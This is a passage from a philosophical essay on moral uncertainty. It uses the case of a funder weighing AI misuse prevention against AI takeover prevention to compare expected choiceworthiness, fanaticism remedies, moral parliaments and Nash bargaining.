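misuse = 4×10^6 + p × 5×10^9

takeover = 2×10^6 + p × 4.5×10^10

Takeover work has the higher total when

p × (4.5×10^10 − 5×10^9) > 4×10^6 − 2×10^6

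p × 4×10^10 > 2×10^6

p > 1/20,000

A funder with a credence of 40% in longtermism gets about 2 billion for misuse and 18 billion for takeover. Multiplying the longtermist figures by 0.4 and ignoring the present-generation view would give almost the same totals. Even if she were 99.99% sure that only living people count, takeover would still rank higher, with 6.5 million to misuse's 4.5 million.

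The threshold of 1 in 20,000 is based on 10^14 future lives, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's figures. The threshold is 5 billion divided by the number of future lives, so with 10^24 lives it falls to 1 in 200 trillion.

MEC also favours takeover work across almost the whole range where the two views disagree. Let r be the takeover risk a dollar removes divided by the misuse risk it would remove. The views disagree when r is between 1/90 and 1/5, and with a 40% credence in longtermism, MEC switches to misuse work at almost exactly 1/90, the longtermist threshold. So if the best takeover projects can't use more money, she should keep funding weaker ones until a dollar removes only about a ninth as much takeover risk as it did at the start, assuming the returns to misuse work stay the same.

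Factual doubts can still change the ranking. The worked case assumes a 1% chance that a misuse catastrophe would be permanent, but the biorisk experts' forecasts implied a chance closer to one in three. If the funder thinks the experts' figure has a 25% chance of being right and the 1% figure has a 75% chance, her average estimate is just over 9%, which is barely high enough for both views to favour misuse work. For a funder using MEC, evidence about whether civilization would recover from a pandemic is therefore much more informative than further arguments about whether future people count.

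### Could the common scale be wrong?

Suppose a present life counts k times as much on the present-generation view as on the longtermist view. The natural choice is k = 1. With credences of 60% and 40%, misuse work ranks higher only if k is above about 13,000, or above 130 trillion if the future holds 10^24 lives. To reverse the ranking by changing the scale, she needs a reason to set k that high.

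Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the right comparison depends on the content of the theories, including the claims offered to justify them. That seems right, and it means that two people who hold the present-generation view might need different scales. If someone holds it because she thinks people who do not yet exist have no moral claims on us, she has no reason to value living people more than a longtermist does, and k should be 1. If she holds it because she thinks we have special duties to our contemporaries, saving one of them may matter more on her view than on an impartial one, though it is hard to believe that it matters 13,000 times more.

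The choice of scale is less obvious when theories overlap in more than one place. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which no number of lives could justify lying. If a life has the same value on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory, and Doug should not tell it. If a lie is instead equally bad on both, saving a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, and he should lie. MacAskill and Ord suggest that he divide his credence between the two scales.

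That advice can go badly wrong for the funder. Suppose she is evenly split between k = 1 and k = 100,000. If she measures everything in longtermist units, a present life counts for about 50,000 on average on the present-generation view, and misuse ranks higher. If she measures everything in present-generation units, a life counts for either 1 or 1/100,000 on the longtermist view, which averages about a half, and takeover ranks much higher. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the ranking depends on which view's unit she holds fixed. She is probably better off choosing one scale she can defend.

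Some philosophers think no such scale exists. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that on a standard reading of expected utility theory, the numbers attached to outcomes only record how a theory ranks gambles and do not measure any real quantity. If so, there is nothing to compare across theories. Hedden thinks this problem can't be solved and takes it as a reason not to hedge between moral views.

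MacAskill and Ord answer that some comparisons between moral theories seem plainly true. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor, and giving to the poor seems to matter more on his view than on common-sense morality. This reply doesn't help with the Total and Average Views, which MacAskill and Ord admit may be incomparable, but it does help a funder whose only doubt is about who counts. For her, the natural scale looks more secure than any of the alternatives, including statistical ones that rescale the views to give each equal influence.

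### Views that only rank the options

The funder faces a harder problem if she takes seriously a view that ranks options without assigning them numerical values. She might think that stopping people from committing mass murder takes priority over preventing other deaths, without thinking that it matters any particular amount more. This murder-first view ranks misuse above takeover, but it provides no value for her to multiply by her credence in the view, which maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires.

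Tarsney argues that moral theories differ in structure much more than most writers on moral uncertainty have assumed. Some only sort options into permissible and impermissible. Others involve infinite values, or several kinds of value that do not trade off against each other. He considers three ways to combine theories like these with theories that assign numbers to options.

One way to handle a theory that only ranks options is to invent the missing numbers, for example by giving each option a point for every option it beats and subtracting a point for every option that beats it. An option's score then depends on which other options are on the list, including ones nobody would choose. Another way is to discard the other theories' numbers and keep only their rankings, but then the funder is ignoring stakes again.

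Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage method. The funder first applies MEC to the views it fits. She then treats the result as a single view, with the combined credence of the views that went into it, and chooses the option most likely to be right.

Suppose her credences are 45% in the present-generation view, 15% in longtermism and 40% in the murder-first view. In the first stage, takeover ranks above misuse, because her credence in longtermism is far more than the tiny share needed. In the second stage, that ranking gets the combined 60% credence of the present-generation and longtermist views, which beats the murder-first view's 40%. She therefore funds takeover work, although she has 85% credence in views that favour misuse.

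Now suppose she becomes certain that the present-generation view is false, and her other credences rise in proportion, to about 27% for longtermism and about 73% for the murder-first view. Misuse now ranks first because she rejected a view that favoured it. MacAskill raised this kind of objection to multi-stage methods in his doctoral thesis. Tarsney replies that every plausible method seems to behave this way in some cases once it also has to handle factual uncertainty. He may be right, but a funder whose budget was reversed for this reason would have good grounds to distrust the method.

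The two-stage method does limit the influence of large numbers. If she gave the murder-first view more than half of her credence, she would fund misuse work no matter how many people might live in the future.

### When the population at stake is large

The longtermist view in the worked case gives each additional future life the same value, as the Total View does. Many philosophers reject the Total View because of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any world full of very happy people, the Total View implies that some much larger world would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Someone who finds this absurd may give the Total View very little credence and expect it to have little influence on her decisions.

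Greaves and Ord show that under MEC, even a small credence in the Total View can determine what an agent should do. They consider an agent who divides her credence among the Total View and several rivals, including the Average View, "variable value" views on which extra people add less and less, and person-affecting views much like the present-generation one. She can slightly benefit the present generation by taking an action that raises the risk of extinction. On the Total View, the expected loss from this action grows without limit as the number of possible future people grows, while on the views that favour the action, its advantage never exceeds a fixed amount. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, there is a future large enough that under MEC she should not take the risk.

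They reach the same result for the decision to settle other planets, and for the much smaller question of whether it is good to add one person whose life is worth living but below average. In the one-person case, the stakes on the Total View do not grow, but the objections on the other views shrink towards nothing as the existing population gets larger.

Greaves and Ord also check whether realistic populations are large enough. They assume that humanity will last another million years in expectation, with 7 billion people per century, and that the present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. With the natural scale, the sacrifice is worth making if the agent's credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in a person-affecting view. The threshold in the worked case is 200 times lower, mainly because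 moving the budget from misuse to takeover changes the chance of permanent catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, 40 times the reduction that Greaves and Ord assume.

Their result covers only theories that assign numerical values, can compare any two outcomes, and never rank outcomes in a circle. It also requires a common scale, but any scale works if it does not change with population size. With scales designed to give each theory an equal say, it is much harder for the Total View to dominate at realistic population sizes. They also have not ruled out a plausible theory that could prevent the Total View from dominating. In the extinction case, such a theory would have to favour the risky action more and more strongly, without limit, as the number of future people endangered increased.

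On critical-level views, adding a person improves the world only if that person's well-being is above a certain level, which may be higher than the level at which life becomes worth living. An agent with credence in several such views should act as if she held a single one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by her credence in each. For example, 40% credence in the Total View (whose critical level is zero) and 10% in a view with a critical level of 50 have the same effect as 50% in a view with a critical level of 10.

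Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future people to be above the averaged level. If so, MEC still favours protecting a large future. But if the funder expected most future lives to be mediocre, or had a lot of credence in views with a very high critical level, saving 45 billion future lives would be worse than saving 5 billion, and MEC would put misuse first. It might even recommend against reducing either risk.

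## Is it a mistake to let astronomical stakes decide?

Under MEC, the funder in the worked case should put takeover first even if she is 99.99% sure that only people alive today count. Many philosophers think a rule with this result must be wrong. They raise two objections, and a change to the rule that answers one may not answer the other.

### Fanaticism and swamping

Fanaticism means letting a very improbable view or outcome settle a decision because its claimed stakes are enormous. The threshold of 1 in 20,000 in the worked case is one example.

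Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A firefighting robot can attend to only one of two rooms before help arrives. One contains a person who has visibly collapsed, and the other has an even chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which slightly favours the room that may contain four people (−1 against −2). It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, on which abandoning the visible person is much worse (−10,000 against −1,000). Weighted by credence, the scores average about −101 for the room that may contain four people and −12 for the other, so under MEC the robot goes to the visible person.

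Swamping means that one view's large numbers decide the outcome whatever the other views imply, even when the credence in that view is not tiny. Suppose the funder has 30% credence in longtermism. Takeover then scores 13.5 billion and misuse 1.5 billion. If misuse work saved 4 billion living people instead of 4 million, with no extra benefit to the future, it would still score only 5.5 billion, so her 70% credence in the present-generation view does not affect the ranking.

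Writers use these words in different ways. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, uses "swamping" for cases in which a very improbable view determines the choice. He also points out that the problem arises because MEC takes account of how much is at stake, which is also what makes it attractive.

Fanaticism seems much harder to accept than swamping. If an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that people are inside a building, she should not demolish it, and nobody would complain that she had ignored the 70% chance that it is empty. Swamping is more troubling when someone decides on behalf of people who disagree. Szabo and colleagues worry that a society won't trust machines that ignore moral views most of its members hold. A government dividing public money might face the same distrust.

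### The objection step by step

The objection to fanaticism can be set out as an argument:

1. A view in which someone has almost no credence should not settle what she does when all the views she takes seriously point the other way.
2. MEC multiplies the stakes on each view by her credence in it and puts no limit on the stakes. However small her credence, large enough stakes will let the view settle what she does.
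3. She cannot reasonably have zero credence in every view on which the stakes are that large.
4. So MEC sometimes lets a view settle what she does when it should not.

The claim about MEC is just arithmetic. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, defends the claim that she cannot rule out all high-stakes views. His examples include longtermism and the "amplification" of a theory, which recommends the same actions for the same reasons but multiplies everything at stake by some large number. Baker argues that we have little reason besides raw intuition to think that a theory is true and its amplification false. MacAskill and colleagues accept that every amplification is a separate theory.

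Amplifications are a problem for longtermists too. Suppose the funder has 40% credence in longtermism and a one-in-a-million credence in an amplified present-generation view, on which each living person matters ten billion times as much as on the ordinary one. MEC now ranks misuse first. A still more extreme version of longtermism could reverse the ranking again, and so on without end. If she gives some credence to every view she cannot rule out, it is hard to see how MEC could produce a stable ranking, let alone one that puts takeover first.

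Infinite stakes are worse, because an option that is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another has an undefined expected choiceworthiness. She could instead choose the option with the highest chance of infinite good minus its chance of infinite harm. But Baker points out that she would then accept a near-certainty of enormous suffering to increase that difference very slightly.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is a problem for decisions under any kind of uncertainty, so whatever solves it for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this, because each available solution either fails or becomes harder to defend when the uncertainty is moral.

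### Capping the stakes

One solution is to use a bounded value function, in which no option can score above some maximum or below some minimum. If the maximum is low enough, nothing can have astronomical stakes.

Baker objects that the funder can't impose a ceiling on the moral theories themselves. The Total View has no ceiling, and he finds it plausible that one person's welfare matters just as much however many other people exist. A theory with a ceiling is a rival to the Total View, which can still dominate her decision if she has any credence in it.

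She could instead leave the theories alone and cap her own response to them. Baker considers converting each score into a utility with the formula

utility = 100 × tanh(score / 100)

where tanh is a function that makes the utility close to the score when the score is small but never lets it exceed 100. Suppose a moderate theory with 99.999% credence scores one option at 10 and another at 5. A fanatical theory with the remaining 0.001% scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. Without the cap, the second option wins by about 15 to 10. With it, the first wins by about 10 to 5.

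The cap can also erase differences that ought to matter. In another of Baker's examples, one theory has 49% credence and 100,000 at stake, and its rival has 51% credence and 10,000 at stake. It seems obvious that the first should win, but both stakes convert to almost exactly 100, so the rival wins on its slightly higher credence.

In the worked case, the answer depends heavily on where the cap is. The table applies the same formula with larger caps.

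| Cap, in lives saved | Credence in longtermism needed to put takeover first |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 96% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 2,700 |
| 100 billion | 1 in 19,000 |
| No cap | 1 in 20,000 |

With a cap of 1 billion, saving 5 billion future lives is already almost as good as any outcome can be, so a longtermist hardly cares whether she saves 5 billion or 45 billion. The difference matters a great deal if the cap is 10 billion. Neither ethical view determines which cap the funder should use, and she could easily pick one that gives the answer she wanted.

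### Ignoring small probabilities

She could also treat any probability below some threshold as zero. A threshold of one in a trillion would not affect the worked case, where longtermism prevails at a probability of 1 in 20,000. To change that result, she would have to ignore risks as probable as those people sensibly insure against.

Baker lists several objections that decision theorists have raised to ignoring small probabilities. Someone who does this will treat a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom as if it were a guaranteed penny. She may also accept a series of trades that together leave her worse off, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

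Like My Favourite Theory, this rule depends on how she divides up her views. Suppose she ignores any view in which she has less than 1 in 10,000 credence. A credence of 1 in 1,000 in longtermism then counts, but not if she splits it equally among twenty versions of longtermism. The rule also depends on how many donors share the takeover budget. If ten million contribute equally, each lowers the risk of takeover by about 1 in 20 billion. They might all ignore a probability that small, even though together they lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which saves 2 million living people in expectation.

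A more principled version says that she should ignore only what she knows is false, even if her credence in it isn't quite zero. This works well against Pascal's mugger, an imaginary stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for your wallet, because you know he is lying. But Baker argues that nobody knows that longtermism is false, or that every amplification of every theory is. This seems right about longtermism, since serious people defend it with arguments and the mugger offers none for his promise.

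### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows a cautious person to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 new species at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first, even though the expected number at the second is higher, at 50.

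For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak's theory uses the formula

value = worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², Sheila's even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so the risky reserve is worth 25 and she chooses the safe one.

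In the worked case, both programmes score higher if longtermism is true, so p is the funder's credence in longtermism. Takeover ranks first when R(p) is more than 1/20,000. With R(p) = p², the credence must be above about 1 in 141. That threshold is less fanatical, but it falls to 1 in 14 million if the future holds 10^24 lives. Baker makes the general point that this approach either leaves every small probability above zero, so large enough stakes still dominate, or reduces some to zero and has all the problems of ignoring small probabilities.

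That calculation includes caution only about which ethical view is true. Pettigrew applies the same caution to how the future might turn out, using a simple model with four possibilities. The model measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
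| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to prevent extinction lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other outcomes in proportion. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

If the donor is moderately cautious, with R(p) = p^1.5, she would, in Sheila's position, prefer 36 species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. Misery then has almost five times the weight of happiness, so preventing extinction looks worse than doing nothing. In the model, a charity that worked towards a peaceful end to humanity would do better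 than either.

Pettigrew finds that this ranking holds across large changes in the probability of extinction and in the donation's effect on that probability. But with R(p) = p^1.5, it reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad. It also reverses if the charity puts enough of its effort into making the future better rather than longer.

Pettigrew suggests that even donors who don't mind risk may have to choose cautiously when they act for the whole of humanity, because most people dislike risk. He gives the example of a mountaineer leading eight roped climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury. He thinks she should turn back, even though the majority would go on. He does not recommend hastening extinction and says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

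Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory of risk or the ethical assumptions. Either way, risk aversion is a poor way to bring longtermism closer to common sense. It might not strengthen the case for work on misuse either. In Pettigrew's miserable future, a small oligarchy may have enslaved almost everyone. A risk-averse longtermist would worry most about the AI danger most likely to lead to such a future, and permanent rule by an AI system seems more likely to do so than a pandemic.

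### Giving each view an equal say

Normalization rescales each view's choiceworthiness scores so that views with equal credence have equal influence. When theories have no natural common scale, MacAskill and colleagues favour equalizing the variance, the average squared distance of a view's scores from their mean. To do this, the funder divides each view's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and then applies MEC.

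If misuse and takeover are the only options, each view has just two scores, which are always two units apart after normalization. Misuse scores 2 higher on the present-generation view and takeover scores 2 higher on the longtermist view, so takeover ranks first if her credence in longtermism is above 50%.

Now add the option of doing nothing, which scores zero on both views. The present-generation scores, in millions, are 4, 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.63. The longtermist scores, in billions, are 5, 45 and 0, with a standard deviation of 20.1. The normalized gaps between misuse and takeover are

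present-generation view: 2 / 1.63 = 1.22 in favour of misuse

longtermist view: 40 / 20.1 = 1.99 in favour of takeover

Takeover ranks first when p × 1.99 is more than (1 − p) × 1.22, which means a credence in longtermism above about 38%.

So a funder with 40% credence in longtermism should put misuse first if she lists two options and takeover first if she lists three, although she would never choose the third. Suppose she then adds a fourth option, funding a reckless laboratory, which would raise the risk of takeover by 0.05 percentage points. The threshold rises to about 42%, so misuse comes first again. As Baker notes, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest using the options that are actually available. But countless terrible ways to spend the money are available, and she would have to decide which to include.

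Baker's main objection is that normalization removes all sensitivity to stakes. He imagines someone evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on a film character, whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems clear that she should spend much more on the poor than on bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right, but normalization gives the two views equal influence. In the worked case, it makes no difference whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24. Ignoring stakes in this way prevents fanaticism but gives up one of the main reasons for using MEC instead of following the most probable view.

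Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but replace the average. They propose ranking options by their median score, weighted by credence, or by a trimmed mean that leaves out the most extreme scores. With only two views, the median is the score on whichever view has more than half the credence, so the stakes don't matter. With a trimmed mean, they can. Suppose the funder discards 5% of her credence at each end. If her credence in longtermism is 1 in 20,000, longtermism has no influence. If it is 30%, longtermism keeps 25 of the remaining 90 percentage points, and takeover still ranks first. Trimming therefore prevents fanaticism but not swamping. That may be what many people want, although somebody still has to choose how much to trim.

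Makins would have the funder average how strongly she would want each option supposing each theory is true, instead of averaging the theories' own scores. She might prefer preventing misuse with a strength of 2 on the present-generation view, and preventing takeover with a strength of 10 on the longtermist view, even though a longtermist's figures imply a much larger ratio. Takeover would then rank first if her credence in longtermism were above 1 in 6.

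This avoids fanaticism for anyone whose desires are not extreme. But Makins's theory covers how to act sensibly given what one wants, and he accepts that someone could follow it and still deserve moral criticism. A funder can't use it to learn how much she ought to care about future people, because it starts from how much she would care.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Because every fix has serious drawbacks, some philosophers argue that the objection's first step is mistaken and that very small probabilities of enormous value should determine what we choose.

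Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* considers two ways to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. Another does research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Under the principle Wilkinson calls Fanaticism, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

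He admits this is counterintuitive but argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, mock jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

A sequence of gambles shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. The first is certain to save a million lives. Each later gamble multiplies the previous one's probability of success by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten, which looks like an improvement. After 985 steps, the probability is about 1 in 20,000 and the number of lives is astronomical. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first.

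Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of uncertain prospects must accept one of three unattractive results. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which here means refusing one of the 985 steps. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

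Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let remote events affect their decisions. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, for example, every happy life already lived leaves less room for improvement. The funder might then have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do about AI. He also argues that she may have to refuse a gamble that she already knows she would accept if she learned more. Tarsney (2023) similarly concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

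These arguments seem to show that no tidy theory will match all our intuitions, but they are less convincing as a reason to accept fanaticism. If we are bad at judging small probabilities, we may also be wrong that all 985 steps are improvements. Accepting fanaticism also has strange practical results. Baker argues that a consistent fanatic would have to search for the theory with the largest infinite payoff, which would lead her away from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism. That search would be unlikely to lead her to work on AI takeover.

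### Does fanaticism win even if we doubt it?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that someone unsure whether to accept fanaticism should mostly act as if it were true.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that value has a ceiling and that it doesn't, and she can have one of three prizes:

- 50,000 units of value, which she gets only if value has a ceiling.
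- 10 billion units, which she gets only if it has no ceiling.
- A one in 10^100 chance of infinite value, again only if it has no ceiling.

The 10 billion units seem better than the 50,000, since both are equally likely and one is much larger. If value has no ceiling and she ought to maximize expected value, the remote chance of infinite value is better than the 10 billion, and therefore also better than the 50,000. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same reasoning applies even if she is almost certain that fanaticism is false.

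One reader, Michael O'Connor, objected that we can't count value like apples. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs only some comparisons between theories, not a common unit for everything, but conceded that it may not work between theories as different as consequentialism and deontology. This does not help the funder much, because both of her ethical views count lives.

A more serious worry is that the argument is circular. On this argument, she should prefer the remote chance of infinite value to the 10 billion units because she would prefer that chance if fanaticism were true. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities could look at the gamble as a whole and refuse it because it will almost certainly yield nothing. Bentham's Bulldog fairly replies that infinite value is possible only if value has no ceiling, so it makes sense to judge it by the standards that would then apply.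 But this reply is much less persuasive when her credence in those standards is tiny.

Baker's capped formula can be used to test whether even a tiny credence in MEC is enough for fanaticism to win. Suppose someone is unsure whether to follow MEC or the capped rule. An ordinary option is worth about 10 under both rules, while a fanatical option has infinite value under MEC and is worth about 5 under the capped rule. If she averages the two rules' values without a cap, the fanatical option wins however small her credence in MEC. If she caps the values in this average at 100, it wins only if her credence in MEC is above about 5%. So fanaticism wins at every credence only if she already uses an uncapped rule to decide between rules. An argument that relies on such a rule assumes what it is meant to prove to someone who is nearly certain that fanaticism is false.

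According to Baker, there is no accepted theory of how to choose between rules like these. He mentions that one could avoid the question by saying that people should follow whichever decision theory is correct, even if they don't know which it is. But Harman and Weatherson say nearly the same thing about morality, so a defender of MEC would have to explain why this is good advice about decision theory but bad advice about ethics.

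### Could the stakes be smaller?

All of this matters less if longtermists have overestimated the stakes. Baker cites David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), which challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long whatever we do now, so preventing one catastrophe saves only a fairly short future. In other work, Tarsney has raised the related doubt that later events may cancel whatever difference we make today.

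A simple model shows how much this would change the worked case. At the present rate, about 13 billion people are born each century. If there is a constant chance each century that humanity ends, or that something else cancels the programme's effect, the expected number of future lives at stake is 13 billion divided by that chance. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. If that risk never fell, the expected number would be about 78 billion. For it to reach 10^14, the risk would have to average about 1 in 7,700 per century.

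If we assume 78 billion future lives, the credence in longtermism needed to put takeover first rises from 0.005% to about 6%. This largely resolves the fanaticism objection, because a credence of 1 in 20,000 is no longer enough to decide the ranking. The swamping objection remains, because a funder with 30% credence in longtermism should still put takeover first by a wide margin.

Misuse would rank first at 30% only if the future held fewer than about 17 billion lives, roughly the number of people who will be born in the next 130 years. In the constant-risk model, the risk would have to be more than 78% per century.

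Longtermists can also reply that the risk may fall, perhaps because people develop better defences or settle other planets. The funder does not have to think this likely, because even a 1 in 6,000 chance of a future with 10^14 lives adds 17 billion lives to the average. She can set this reply aside if she is willing to ignore chances that small, but misuse would still rank first only if she believed that humanity is more likely than not to end within a century.

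## How would a moral parliament divide the effort?

In a moral parliament, each ethical view gets delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, and the delegates vote or bargain, whereas MEC averages the views' scores. A funder with 30% credence in longtermism can imagine 100 delegates, of whom 30 are longtermists and 70 care only about people alive today. She then spends her budget as they decide.

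Newberry and Ord (2021) write in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) offered it as a metaphor that he and Ord did not think was exactly right. He gave the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly let her live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for winning on the few they care about most. As a result, she might donate part of her income to research on existential risk.

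### Why a lottery makes delegates compromise

If a majority decided each vote, the 70 present-generation delegates would always win and would have no reason to negotiate. The parliament would then always follow the most probable view. Bostrom's remedy, which Newberry and Ord develop, is to tell the delegates that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes (proportional-chances voting). Before voting, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree to back a compromise.

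Suppose a parliament has 60 delegates on one side and 40 on the other, and it chooses by a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Each side scores its own favourite option at 10 and the other side's at 0. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the majority can expect 6 on average and the minority 4. If someone proposes an option that both sides score at 8, everyone should vote for it. Without the lottery, the majority would turn it down, because they could get 10 by outvoting the minority.

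A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. Bostrom, Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes always wins. We can stipulate this belief because the delegates are imaginary, whereas members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the result with Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. The pie is best on the most probable view, and the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine,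 and none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think she would end up with the curry, though the example isn't detailed enough to prove it.

The worked case is less favourable to compromise. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the lottery saves an average of 3.4 million living people (70% of 4 million plus 30% of 2 million) and 17 billion future people. Spending 70% of the budget on misuse and 30% on takeover would save the same numbers if every dollar does as much good as the last. Delegates who care only about expected lives therefore have no reason to prefer this split to the lottery, and any other split would be worse than the lottery for one group.

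If the delegates make the deal anyway, takeover gets 30% of the budget. If they don't, misuse gets all of it, because the largest vote actually decides and misuse has 70 votes. So the model gives no definite answer here. It gives a clearer one if returns diminish, because on both views a split then saves more lives than the lottery.

Newberry and Ord also argue that MEC is bad at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Many people would choose the third, but MEC never will, because one of the extreme options always has a higher average, whatever the credences and scales. This is a fair objection to MEC when the choice cannot be divided. It matters less for a budget, because spending half on each extreme option would score 5 on both views, which is better than the third option's 4.

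### Bargaining step by step

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) makes the idea of a moral parliament more precise by treating it as a negotiation without votes, using a method that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people.

The method starts with each view's utilities, which are its scores for the options on its own scale. The scores must also represent how the view ranks gambles, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. Next comes the disagreement point, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. An option's gain on a view is its utility minus the utility of the disagreement point. The funder rules out any option with a negative gain on either view, since one group of delegates would reject it. She then chooses the option with the highest value of

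Nash product = (gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2)

The product is zero if either gain is zero, so it tends to favour options that do reasonably well on both views. The credences in the exponents are the views' bargaining power. In Nash's original version, all the bargainers have equal power. As Kaczmarek and colleagues explain, he showed that his is the only solution that meets four conditions:

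1. Changing the unit in which a bargainer measures utility makes no difference.
2. No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
3. Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
4. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference.

In the worked case, let t be the share of the budget that goes to takeover and p the funder's credence in longtermism. Suppose that returns are linear and that if the delegates fail to agree, she does nothing, which saves nobody. The gains are then

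present-generation view: 4 − 2t (in millions of lives)

longtermist view: 5 + 40t (in billions of lives, leaving out the few million present ones)

and the Nash product is

(4 − 2t)^(1 − p) × (5 + 40t)^p

Moving money to takeover raises the longtermist gain by some percentage and lowers the present-generation gain by another. The product is highest when these percentages, weighted by credence, cancel out:

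p × 40 / (5 + 40t) = (1 − p) × 2 / (4 − 2t)

This gives

t = (17p − 1) / 8

| Credence in longtermism | Share of the budget for takeover |
|---|---|
| Below 1/17 (5.9%) | Nothing |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 50% | 94% |
| Above 9/17 (52.9%) | Everything |

With 30% credence in longtermism, the funder spends about half of her money on preventing takeover. That share is larger than 30% because the present-generation delegates have less to lose than the longtermist delegates. Spending everything on preventing takeover would still save half as many living people as the present-generation delegates could hope for, but spending everything on preventing misuse would save only a ninth as many future people as the longtermists could hope for.

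The size of the future makes no difference to which split is chosen. If the future held 10^24 lives instead of 10^14, the longtermist gain from every split would be 10^10 times as large. At 30% credence, that would multiply every Nash product by (10^10)^0.3, or 1,000, so the same split would still rank first. Changing the unit of one view also multiplies all the products by the same number, so the funder doesn't need the common scale that MEC requires.

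Her answer depends on how the options compare within each view. If takeover work saved 450 billion future lives instead of 45 billion, and nothing else changed, its share of the effort would rise from 51% to 59%. That share would never exceed 60%, however many future lives the work saved.

How finely she divides her views also doesn't matter. If she splits longtermism into two versions that score the options identically, with 15% credence in each, their exponents add up to 30% and the product is the same.

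### What happens if the delegates disagree?

The delegates are imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the funder should pick an assumed outcome, called the disagreement point, that leads to sensible advice. They suggest doing nothing, holding a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals the funder's credence in it, or using a point that combines the worst result on each view.

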